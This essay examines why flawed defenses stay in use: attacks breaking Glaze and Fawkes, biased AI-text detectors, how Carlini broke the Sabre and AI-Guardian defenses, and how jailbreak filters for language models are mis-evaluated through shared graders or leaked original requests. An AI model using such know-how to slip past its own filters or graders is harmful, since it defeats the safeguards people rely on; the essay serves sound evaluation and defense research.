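*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) had made this argument about Fawkes, a program that alters people's photographs so that face recognition systems trained on them will later fail to recognize those people. Fawkes came from the same Chicago laboratory as Glaze and was downloaded nearly one million times, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*.

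Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the situation as a game played in rounds. In each round, a user posts altered photographs and a company collects them. The company can combine photographs from every earlier round and choose its training method after seeing them. If it ever finds a method that copes with the alterations from one past round, it can train on that round's photographs and ignore everything newer. People's faces change slowly, so old photographs stay useful for years. To protect someone, an alteration therefore has to work against every future method.

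The researchers tested two ways the company could defeat the protection, using photographs of 530 celebrities and averaging the results over 20 protected people. An older face recognition system misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. When the researchers retrained the system on examples they had made with the public tools, it recognized protected people as well as unprotected people.

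The other way was to wait. Fawkes's developers released a major update in April 2021 that fooled its target system every time. But it failed against MagFace, a system published a month earlier that the researchers had not adapted to Fawkes. The update didn't help earlier users much either. When half of a person's photographs had the original protection and half had the new one, the target system made mistakes only 6% of the time.

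Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the two sides cannot keep catching up with each other, because the people who alter their pictures always have to move first.

The argument applies less well to art than to faces. A typical face recognition system compares a new photograph with those it has on file and returns the closest match, so a single unaltered photograph can undo most of the protection. A model that learns a style draws on many pictures at once, which may be why Shan and colleagues found that Glaze still worked when three quarters of an artist's pictures were unprotected. Artists' styles can also change in ways their faces don't, so old pictures may become less useful to a forger.

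But that result assumed that the forger trained on every picture, protected or not. A forger who can tell which pictures are protected can train on only the rest. As few as 20 pictures are enough, and many established artists had posted more than that before Glaze existed.

### More downloads after each failure

The laboratory's head, Ben Zhao, estimated that people downloaded Glaze 2.3 million times between May 2023 and May 2024, according to Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison*. Hönig and colleagues published their attack in June 2024. Zhao later told the University of Chicago Magazine that Glaze had reached five million downloads in 21 months, which would be about the end of 2024. The LightShed project page, from mid-2025, gives 8.8 million for Glaze and Nightshade together. The most recent figure, in LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*, is more than 13 million for the two tools. That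 biography is undated but mentions a nonprofit that Zhao launched in April 2026.

These numbers suggest that the attacks did not deter many people. They don't measure how many people use the tools, since an artist who installs an update may be counted again. An attack could even raise the total, because users had to download version 2.1 to get the fix. All the counts seem to come from the tools' developers. The Glaze team kept maintaining the program after these attacks and released version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards.

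### Is an imperfect deterrent worth having?

The Glaze team and its critics disagree mainly about what follows from the failures. The team points out that people find virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters useful even though none of them stops everything. It argues that artists are losing work now and that a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it. It expects artists to update the program and treat their pictures again when new attacks appear.

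The critics' own figures give this argument some support. When the forger did not try to get around Glaze, raters preferred the forgery made from protected art to the one made from unprotected art 30% of the time; 50% would have meant no protection. So the tool did make careless copies worse. Even the best single method of getting around the protection usually scored somewhat below 50%. Many forgers are presumably hobbyists who will move on to another artist if the first results look bad, although newer image generators have made it much easier to try again.

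The comparison with virus scanners is weaker. A scanner that misses one virus can be updated to stop the next, but if Glaze fails on a picture, the forger can keep that picture for good. Protecting a picture with Glaze is more like encrypting a message that an enemy can record now and decode in ten years.

Hönig and colleagues also worry that a weak tool could leave artists worse off than no tool, because they might post work they would otherwise have kept private. Suppose posting a portfolio brings an artist $10,000 of work, a forger who copied the style would cost them $30,000, and the chance of this is 50% without protection. Posting would lose the artist $5,000 on average, so they stay offline. If they believe Glaze cuts the chance to 10%, posting seems to gain them $7,000. If it really cuts the chance only to 40%, they lose $2,000 on average, which they would have avoided by staying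 offline.

For an artist who has to post pictures to make a living, the same weak protection cuts the expected loss from copying from $15,000 to $12,000. It is worth having as long as treating the pictures costs less than $3,000 in time and lost quality.

Many artists seem to have been close to the first situation. In the survey that Shan and colleagues ran before releasing Glaze, over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove work, or had already done so. But nobody seems to have measured how many changed their minds because of Glaze, so we can't tell which group is larger.

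Users can make this choice sensibly only if they know how well the tool works. The Glaze website is fairly open about the tool's limits. It warns that the program is "not a permanent solution", that a future method could expose art that is protected today, and that it works less well on styles that models already know. It also links to two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one by Hönig and colleagues.

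But the page doesn't mention LightShed, and it says that cropping, compressing, resizing or adding noise to a picture won't break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that adding noise alone significantly weakened the protection in version 1. A reader who read no further than the page's reassurance would be too confident in Glaze. The page's warnings also don't include any numbers.

### Detectors of AI-written text

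Schools have a similar problem with programs that are supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. When OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023, it reported that, on a set of difficult English texts, the detector recognized 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July, citing its low accuracy.

Those rates would have made the detector almost useless for accusing anyone. Suppose AI wrote 20 of 100 essays. The detector would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 that students wrote themselves, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

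Some students were much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their wording more predictable. The sample was small, and the study did not test the detector from Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used.

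Turnitin said its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Vanderbilt University turned the feature off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false accusations. The university also complained that Turnitin had not explained in any detail how the detector worked.

In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, 68% of teachers reported using an AI detector in the 2023–24 school year, well above the share a year earlier. Before that school year began, OpenAI had withdrawn its AI detector and Liang and colleagues had published their study.

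However, some detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free one across many kinds of text. The commercial detectors all did better. The best of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages and on text run through software meant to disguise AI writing. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much AI-written text.

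A school that uses a detector today is therefore not necessarily using one that researchers have shown to fail, since the 2023 results are a poor guide to the best current products. But even a small error rate matters when a school checks every paper. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university with 75,000 human-written papers a year would wrongly flag 375 of them, and a teacher looking at one of those papers would have no easy way to tell that the flag was wrong.

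### What keeps people using them

Artists probably keep using Glaze mainly because they have no good alternative, and in that position even a weak defense may be reasonable to keep. They can stop posting, but 55% of the surveyed artists who expected to withdraw work thought it would significantly affect their careers. Websites can ask programs that collect training data not to visit, but Fast Company Middle East reports that this can also hide the artist from search engines. The law offers limited help too, since copyright protects particular works and not a general style.

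Teachers have more alternatives. They can have students write in class, ask for drafts, or talk to students about their essays. These take time that a teacher with 150 essays may not have, so the detector's main attraction may be its speed. Companies that keep breakable prompt injection filters are in a better position than either group because they can put other defenses behind the filter.

Users also find it hard to notice when Glaze fails. An artist may never hear about a forger who copied their style, and if nobody copies it, they can't tell whether Glaze prevented this or nobody tried. An artist could fine-tune a model on their own protected work and look at the results, but that takes some technical skill and tests only one method of copying. Glaze's developers keep the code private to make adaptive attacks harder, which also makes independent testing harder. They were unable to share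 the code when Hönig and colleagues asked for it.

Schools could test their detectors much more easily. Essays handed in before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people. A school could run a few hundred of them through the detector and count the false alarms, with a separate count for students who had learned English as a second language. This wouldn't show how much AI writing the detector misses, but it would measure how often it wrongly flags innocent students. Without such a test, teachers get very little feedback on whether the detector is right, because students often deny having used AI whether or not they did.

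Suppliers' interests more plausibly explain why people keep using detectors than why they keep using Glaze. Turnitin sells its software to schools, while OpenAI gave its detector away and could drop it without losing sales. This fits the idea that sellers defend weak products for longer, but it is only one comparison, and OpenAI's detector may have been worse.

Glaze is free, and its team says that research grants pay for it and that it doesn't plan to make a profit. In *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*, Zhao told Lovelace (2026) that his new nonprofit's tools would always be free for individual artists, though he was interested in selling licenses to companies. The team does have a reputation to protect, and so do its critics, who gain attention by breaking a famous tool. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both the study of face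 recognition and the 2024 test of Glaze. Still, the developers did more than many companies do when they published a reply within days that acknowledged part of the damage and linked to the attack.

Failed defenses may survive partly because their mistakes harm people other than those who chose them. When a detector wrongly flags a student's work, the student suffers, while the teacher and the seller may never learn of the mistake. Vanderbilt's decision suggests that an institution can take this harm seriously once someone works out how many students are affected. Artists who choose Glaze bear most of the loss themselves when it fails, so they have a strong reason to drop it if they think it does more harm than good. Many have apparently kept it, so shifting the harm onto others can't be the whole explanation for why failed defenses survive.

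Perhaps users don't hear about the failures. This is hard to judge, because there seems to be no survey of whether Glaze users know about the attacks. Both LightShed and the 2024 attack received public attention, and the artists who declined to join the 2024 test had at least heard from the researchers that the tools had limits. The wording on the Glaze website could mislead others. But even a well-informed artist would struggle to decide whether to rely on version 2.2 based on a 40% success rate in a test of version 1.1.1.

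Some artists may also value Glaze for reasons that still hold after it has been broken. Scientific American reports that such tools gave one artist some peace of mind, and that another called Glaze her "mace and…ax" against AI companies. In the original survey, many artists objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. Using Glaze on a picture may be a way to refuse permission, and a forger who removes the protection has to ignore that refusal. An artist who uses Glaze for this reason loses little when someone breaks it, unless they also relied on it to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

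## Does requiring adaptive attacks keep weak defenses out of print?

The usual advice to authors is to try hard to break their own defenses before publishing them. This probably keeps some weak defenses out of print, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Self-testing is mostly a professional norm, which many authors ignore and reviewers don't always enforce.

### What the guidelines ask for

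Carlini and colleagues published the best-known guidelines for evaluating defenses in 2019, mainly for image classifiers. They recommend that researchers state a threat model, design attacks against their own defense, check that those attacks work properly, and release their code.

Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive attack the most important part of any paper on a defense. They say that once developers have finished building a defense, they should take the attacker's role, consider what could beat it, and show that each candidate attack fails. They consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility", and they see no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know that the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they later regretted not making that reason clear.

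When an attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attack may be faulty, and the guidelines list simple checks that help tell which. An attacker who is allowed to change a picture more should succeed at least as often. An attack that adjusts the picture in many small steps should beat one that takes a single step. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who can't. With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the results break any of these rules, the attack is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defense works.

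The guidelines also cover how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 pictures. If they succeed on different pictures, an attacker who can try both will succeed on all 100, but a table that lists the attacks separately shows 50% for each. Authors should therefore count a picture as a failure of the defense if any of the attacks works on it.

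Authors should release their code because a short conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense, and outsiders can find mistakes in the code that aren't visible in the paper. They should also release the trained model they tested, since other groups may not be able to afford to train one.

Carlini and colleagues turned this advice into a checklist but warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good test. They think a useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy them all. A reviewer therefore can't judge a paper by counting the items it satisfies.

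### What conferences and NIST require

Some conferences have made parts of this advice official. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading security conferences, says in its guidance on machine learning papers for the 2027 meeting that all submissions "should provide a threat model". It has to cover who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, and how general and practical the attack is. USENIX doesn't mention adaptive attacks in the guidance. For the 2026 meeting, it was stricter about code and data, which authors "are required to openly share" when they submit.

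The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another of the four, only "strongly encouraged" authors to provide such material for 2027. It publishes a short review with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can reply in print or revise the paper to get a concern removed. Readers could learn from the review that the reviewers had doubts about the attacks, but only if the reviewers noticed a problem.

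NIST, the US standards agency, can only advise. It describes its guidelines on attacks against AI, a 2025 survey by Vassilev and colleagues, as "voluntary". The group intends them to inform later standards and practice guides, so the advice could eventually become part of binding requirements.

Threat models and code are easier to require than good attacks, because an official can see at a glance whether a paper includes them. Judging whether the authors attacked their defense well takes an expert and sometimes several days. In practice, each reviewer decides how much attack testing to ask for.

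### How many authors comply

The best count of how many papers consider adaptive attackers covers defenses against backdoors. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with about 55% doing so at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

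Security reviewers may be stricter, but the difference could also be due to chance. The review covers 133 papers from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences. If we treat these as samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points in favor of the AI conferences to 28 points in favor of the security ones.

In the introduction to the same review, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them, which is hard to reconcile with 58%. They may mean a stricter kind of test, since a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without giving that attacker full knowledge of the defense. But they don't explain the difference, and their conclusion repeats the 58%. They also write that researchers "almost never" report how long a defense takes to run, which fits, since about 5% of the papers did. The 58% is the better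 figure because it comes from a count, but it probably overstates how many authors tested their defenses thoroughly.

Nobody seems to have measured whether adaptive testing keeps weak defenses out of print. Doing so would require attacking both the defenses that had such tests and those that didn't, and comparing how many failed.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 of the defenses, using five existing attacks. On ImageNet-1K, a large collection of realistic photographs, only one defense stopped nearly all the attacks and kept the classifier accurate. The others let attacks through, ruined the classifier's accuracy or failed to finish. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defenses look worse than they are. Still, the results suggest that many defenses have problems that ordinary attacks can reveal if the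 test pictures are realistic. About 73% of the papers had used small, simple pictures, and requiring adaptive attacks wouldn't change that.

A rule requiring adaptive attacks would miss other problems in research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely. These figures don't measure adaptive testing, because its absence isn't one of the nine pitfalls. Nearly half of the papers use language models as tools, for example to find flaws in software, rather than studying the models' own security.

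The most common pitfall does matter for testing defenses. Of the 72 papers, 53 didn't give enough detail to identify the exact model used, and none of those 53 discussed this. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found success rates of 4.6% and 16.1%. If researchers tested one version without a defense and the other with it, a useless defense could seem to stop 71% of successful attacks, or to more than triple them.

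### The Sabre case

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper with mathematically impossible results. The paper introduced Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of pictures or recordings before a classifier processes them. Its developers reported that attacks on a standard set of small color photographs succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best existing defense.

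In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) explains one of the impossible results with a check that requires no computing. The pictures are of handwritten digits, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture into the same solid grey, because no pixel's brightness is more than 0.5 away from the midpoint.

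Once all the pictures are identical, the classifier has no way to tell them apart. If it always answers "7", it is right only about the pictures that used to be 7s. Guessing at random doesn't help either. If the classifier answers with digit *d* with probability *p*<sub>*d*</sub>, and the ten digits are equally common, its expected accuracy is

(*p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>9</sub>) × 1/10 = 1/10.

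No classifier can exceed 10% accuracy against an attack that is allowed changes of 0.5, yet a graph in the Sabre paper showed over 60%. The other account of the case, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), gives a figure of about 92.66%, which OpenAI's GPT-4 estimated from the Sabre paper. Carlini doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both numbers are far above what is possible. The 2019 guidelines had already described checking accuracy against the 10% limit.

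Another warning sign in the paper was that, on a set of spoken commands, the classifier protected by Sabre was more accurate under several attacks than with no attack. It was right 91% to 96% of the time under those attacks, compared with 83.6% without one.

Carlini printed the Sabre developers' replies to these criticisms in full. The developers agreed that the 10% limit was "theoretically sound" but said this didn't guarantee that an attack would find the necessary changes. That is true, but it means their 60% measured how weak the attacks were and gave little information about Sabre. On the recordings, they said that Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise, and that ordinary recordings contain some noise too. Carlini answered that doing nothing would still have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

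The two sides also disagreed about what an adaptive attack is. The Sabre paper said that Sabre was almost as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. Its developers explained that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most successful of several existing attacks for each input, and that they considered designing new attacks against Sabre "outside the scope of the paper". A reviewer who only checked whether the paper reported adaptive attacks could therefore have concluded that it did. A rule that requires adaptive attacks has to define them, and someone has to check that each paper uses that definition.

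Carlini found that one line of the developers' test code had replaced Sabre's gradient, which attackers use to find adversarial examples, with a much less useful estimate. With that line corrected, accuracy on attacked digits fell below 5%, and a longer attack reduced it to zero. The developers acknowledged the break and released new code with an extra step that rounded the brightness of each pixel. The paper hadn't mentioned this step because, they said, it wasn't an important part of the defense.

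The new step contained a mistake that made the gradient point away from adversarial examples. Carlini changed one line to correct for this and broke the defense again. On the digits, his attack now succeeded only 21% of the time, but researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone limited attacks to a 13% success rate, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the defense. On the color photographs, the attack always succeeded, though Carlini had to train that model himself with the developers' code.

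The developers then said the photographs needed a different adjustment. Carlini says he emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and asked the conference's program chairs to help, but got nothing he could test. He published his criticism on May 6, two weeks before the conference. In late May the developers sent him code with about 300 changed lines, and he broke that version by disabling one line.

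Releasing code worked as the guidelines intended, since Carlini could hardly have found these mistakes without it. But he found them after the conference had accepted the paper, and the reviewers could have caught the impossible results from the paper alone. Carlini sympathizes with reviewers as overworked volunteers, and thinks many people don't realize how hard these defenses are to build. He says reviewers should treat a very strong claim about adversarial examples as they would a claim to have solved the most famous problem in theoretical computer science, where even someone who knows little about the field would ask for an expert.

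Language models could help with some of this work. Carlini gave GPT-4 the guidelines and images from the Sabre paper, and it correctly explained why both results were suspicious. The developers objected that language models make factual mistakes and shouldn't judge research. Carlini had checked the answers, but he had told the model which paragraph or figure to focus on, so the test doesn't show that it would have found the problems on its own. A conference could still run such checks on every submission and have a person confirm any problems they flag.

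A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a similar paper on AI-Guardian, an image defense that relies on a secret change to each picture. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) reduced the defense's robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, and its developers acknowledged that the attack worked. The 8% is the share of attacks that failed to produce the particular wrong answer Carlini wanted; the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The AI-Guardian paper also contained an impossible result. Its attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice the full range from black to white, which is more than enough to replace any picture with any other.

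Two years in a row, a prestigious conference accepted papers with errors that reviewers would have caught by following the published guidelines. We can't use these two cases to estimate how often reviewers miss such mistakes, since Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure.

### Can authors attack their own work?

Even authors who follow the rule have a reason not to try too hard, since they may lose months of work and a publication if they find an attack that works. Tramèr's group broke thirteen defenses whose authors had all tried adaptive attacks, so merely requiring such attacks would not have kept any of the thirteen out of print.

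Authors can also fool themselves. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have worked hard on a defense easily conclude that it works when the first attacks fail.

Reviewers can make it harder to publish a defense that was tested only against a weak attack. They can ask the authors to try the new attack on a defense that is already known to be broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new defense is not evidence that the new defense works. They can also ask whether the attack succeeds once the defense is removed, or whether doubling the number of steps makes it succeed more often. If doubling helps, the authors stopped too soon. These checks can't show that the authors thought of the best attack, but they would expose some of the worst tests.

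Another remedy is to have someone else attack the defense. Carlini thinks hundreds of people could now break defenses like Sabre and is surprised that so few try. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such paper at a leading security conference before he does.

### Harder targets in language models

Adaptive attacks are also harder to require for language models than for image classifiers, for several reasons given in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An attack on an image classifier aims for a wrong label and can change the picture only within a clear limit, whereas a harmful answer from a language model has no exact definition and an attacker can type anything. Without a measure of how far an attack has gone, reviewers can't check a claim with anything like the solid grey picture.

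Strong attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. A computer can calculate how to adjust a pixel a little at a time, but words don't change gradually. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, human experts still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did, so an author can't run a standard program and be confident that it found the strongest attack.

Grading can also hide failures. Suppose a developer builds a filter from the same AI model that later grades the test, and this model misses 20% of harmful answers. The filter lets that 20% through, the grader misses the same answers, and the developer reports an attack success rate of zero. A stronger attack wouldn't correct the number, because the grader marks as harmless every answer the filter lets through. A different grader would help, and so would having people read a sample of the answers, though Rando and colleagues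 note that people without the relevant expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

These difficulties make adaptive tests less certain, but Nasr's group showed that the tests can still reveal failures that static ones miss. Authors should report how many attempts they allowed and how much time people spent on the attacks, so that readers can judge how strongly a low success rate supports a defense.

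### Are the assumed attackers too strong?

Under the guidelines, authors should imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who knows how the defense works and will spend any amount of time trying to break it. Few real attackers are like this. A spammer, for example, usually can't see inside the filter and may give up after an hour. Reviewers who reject every defense that a determined expert could beat may keep out some that would stop most real attackers.

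AI-Guardian's developers made a version of this argument, reasoning that attackers would have to hack into a server to learn the secret change, which wouldn't be easy. But Carlini worked out the change using only information available to attackers under the developers' threat model, including the classifier's scores for the pictures he submitted. Assumptions about what attackers can't do also need testing, as much as the defense itself does.

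The guidelines also let authors assume a weaker attacker if they give a good reason. Carlini and colleagues object to limits that no real attacker would face. For example, few attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Sabre's developers said their threat model covered only attacks that use the gradient. Carlini replied that an attacker who can calculate the gradient can also ignore it.

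A defense that stops only unsophisticated attackers could still deserve publication if its authors claim no more than that. Carlini answers that hundreds of papers already describe defenses against fixed sets of attacks, so one more would add little. This seems right for most research papers, but a company might reasonably want to know which of those defenses is cheapest or causes the fewest false alarms. Reviewers could accept a paper that answered such a question without claiming that the defense would stop an expert. They would also have to consider how the defense affects ordinary users. According to the guidelines, if attacks are rare and do little damage, any loss of accuracy on normal inputs may outweigh the benefit.

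### A mistake that stronger attacks don't reveal

Some tests exaggerate a defense's benefit because they give the defender too much information. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) examines systems in which a filter screens requests before they reach a language model. A harmful request can fail because the filter blocks it or because the model refuses it. Researchers usually report only the combined result and credit the filter with all of it.

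Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately for WildGuard, a text filter placed in front of two models. They used 100 harmful requests in each test and changed only what the filter received.

| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
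| The original request before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The cases in the first two rows could happen in real use, but the one in the last row could not, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't send the original along with it. A researcher, however, has both versions on file and can easily give the filter the original by mistake.

This mistake made the filter look much better than it was. The filter seemed to reduce the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points with the original request, but reduced it by only 9 to 20 points with the disguised request, and one of those four reductions was too small to rule out chance. Another defense, ECSO, lost almost all of its apparent benefit of 8 to 38 points. A third, SemanticSmooth, did about equally well either way, because it protects the model by rewording whatever the attacker sends.

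A better disguise would not expose the problem, because the filter would still receive the undisguised request. A researcher could follow all the usual advice about giving the attacker enough knowledge and effort and still make this mistake.

It isn't clear how common the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues traced it to ECSO's original code, which has only one place to store the request and so can't distinguish the original version from the disguised one. They then examined the code of four other projects and a widely used collection of test requests. The collection stores both versions together without labeling them, so other researchers could easily mix them up. But the only inflated results they identified were their own measurements of ECSO, and they don't claim that the error is widespread.

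Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the whole system from the outside, so that the filter receives exactly what an attacker would send. They can also report how many requests the filter itself blocked. This takes no extra experiments, because the filter always refuses with the same message, and anyone with the saved answers can count how often that message appears.

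## What would preregistration change?

Authors can attack their own defense properly and still mislead readers if they test it in several ways and publish only the test it passed. Preregistration makes this harder because researchers have to choose the test in advance. It could also reveal many failures that now go unreported. But it can't make a weak test stronger, and experience in other sciences suggests that it works best when someone checks whether researchers followed their plans.

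### From plan to publication

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, method and planned analysis, and upload the document to a site that records the date and prevents later changes. They may keep the plan hidden until they finish. When they publish the results, they link to the plan so readers can compare it with the study, and they explain any departures from it. Usually nobody reviews the plan in advance or promises to publish the results.

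A registered report adds both of these. The researchers send a journal the introduction and methods of their paper before they collect any data, so reviewers can point out mistakes while there is still time to fix them. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for brain researchers, the researchers can then make only minor changes to the method, and only with the editor's approval, but they can still add unplanned analyses. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan.

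The journal *Cortex* introduced this format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes a similar system that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson had started at a European journal in the mid-1970s.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine shows why a register is useful. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, but only 48% of those with negative results. Researchers could calculate the second figure only because they had a list of trials that included unpublished ones, and no such list exists for AI defenses. The US government's register of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries.

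In psychology, the best evidence concerns registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports.

Preregistration without review has a weaker record. Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed the evidence from several sciences in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* and called it mixed. Two studies found fewer positive results among preregistered papers, but both counted registered reports as preregistered. The one study of preregistration alone found that the share of null results differed by only one percentage point between preregistered and ordinary papers.

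Pick and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers often don't follow their plans. Several studies found that researchers had changed their hypotheses or analyses without saying so. Many plans were also too vague to rule much out. In one large study, preregistration prevented researchers from picking the analysis that gave the result they wanted, but only if they had filed a detailed analysis plan.

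Some evidence suggests that plain preregistration may do some good. *Preregistration in practice*, the study that found the one-point difference, describes earlier work in which the average effect was about as small in plainly preregistered papers (0.22 on a standard scale) as in registered reports (0.18), compared with a median of 0.36 in ordinary papers. Still, preregistration seems to restrain researchers only weakly when nobody checks the plan.

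### One hundred defenses

Suppose researchers build 100 defenses, of which 10 are effective. All 10 pass a static test, but so do 45 of the 90 ineffective ones. If the researchers publish only the successes, readers see 55 defenses that seem to work, of which only 10 (18%) are effective.

Now suppose everyone has to publish every result. Readers also learn of 45 failures, which could save other groups from trying the same ideas. But there are still 55 apparent successes, of which 10 are real, so a reader choosing among them is no better off than before.

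An adaptive test helps much more. If all 10 effective defenses pass it but only 5 ineffective ones do, 10 of the 15 defenses that pass (67%) are effective.

This assumes that each group tests its defense once. But a group can try another model, another set of attacks or another way of grading the answers until the defense passes. If an ineffective defense has a 10% chance of passing by luck in each configuration, and the configurations are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The group can then publish a configuration that passed and leave out the rest.

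Unreported retries would make even a good test unreliable. In the adaptive test above, an ineffective defense had a 5 in 90 chance of passing. If those passes were due to luck, and each group could make 20 independent tries without reporting the failures, about 61 of the 90 ineffective defenses would pass at least once.

| Test | Effective defenses that pass | Ineffective defenses that pass | Share of passes that are real |
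|---|---|---|---|
| Static, one try | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 18% |
| Adaptive, one try | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 67% |
| Adaptive, best of 20 tries | 10 of 10 | about 61 of 90 | 14% |

In practice, attempts at the same defense are not independent, so the damage would usually be smaller. Preregistration could prevent most of it, because a group that had named one configuration in advance would have to report that configuration or list all 20.

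### Proposals for AI

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. The experiment tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Vaccaro created 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers.

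Each version produced a score, where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above one. A researcher could therefore have reported that language models behave like people, that they don't, or that they do the opposite. Some of this variation may come from real differences between the nine models rather than arbitrary choices. But a researcher who tested all nine and reported only three could present a selected result as a broad one.

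Vaccaro proposes a form on which researchers would give the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for handling refusals and unusable answers. They would also have to disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. The form is for behavioral experiments, but people who test defenses make many of the same choices. A refusal, for example, can count as a success for the defense, a failure to do the user's task, or missing data.

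Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a procedure for AI evaluations in general. It has six phases:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for and what would count as success.
2. Choose the test methods and the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check how reliable it is.
6. Draw conclusions, and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

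Evaluators can return to an earlier phase, but they have to document the change. Carro and colleagues applied the procedure to five existing studies, which they rewrote to fit it, and one hypothetical case. These cases therefore show that evaluators could use the procedure, but not that it would change what they report.

Carro and colleagues also let evaluators file the plan privately, for example with a regulator or review board. This makes sense for a test that involves dangerous information. But if a company files a plan privately and then drops the study, the public won't know that anything is missing. A public entry with few details would be more useful for spotting unreported failures than a detailed private one.

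In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a public register of AI safety experiments and decided it probably wasn't a good idea. Someone would have to screen out incompetent work, and the people best able to do this may have better uses for their time. Much safety research is private and would never appear in the register. Researchers also shouldn't have to publish dangerous results, but if they register a study and never report on it, that may hint at what they found. As easier alternatives, Scher suggests that respected researchers speak up for negative results and that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

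These are good reasons not to start with a register of all AI safety research. They apply less to a register limited to final tests of defenses that their authors want others to use, because it would have far fewer entries and the authors would already be planning to publish.

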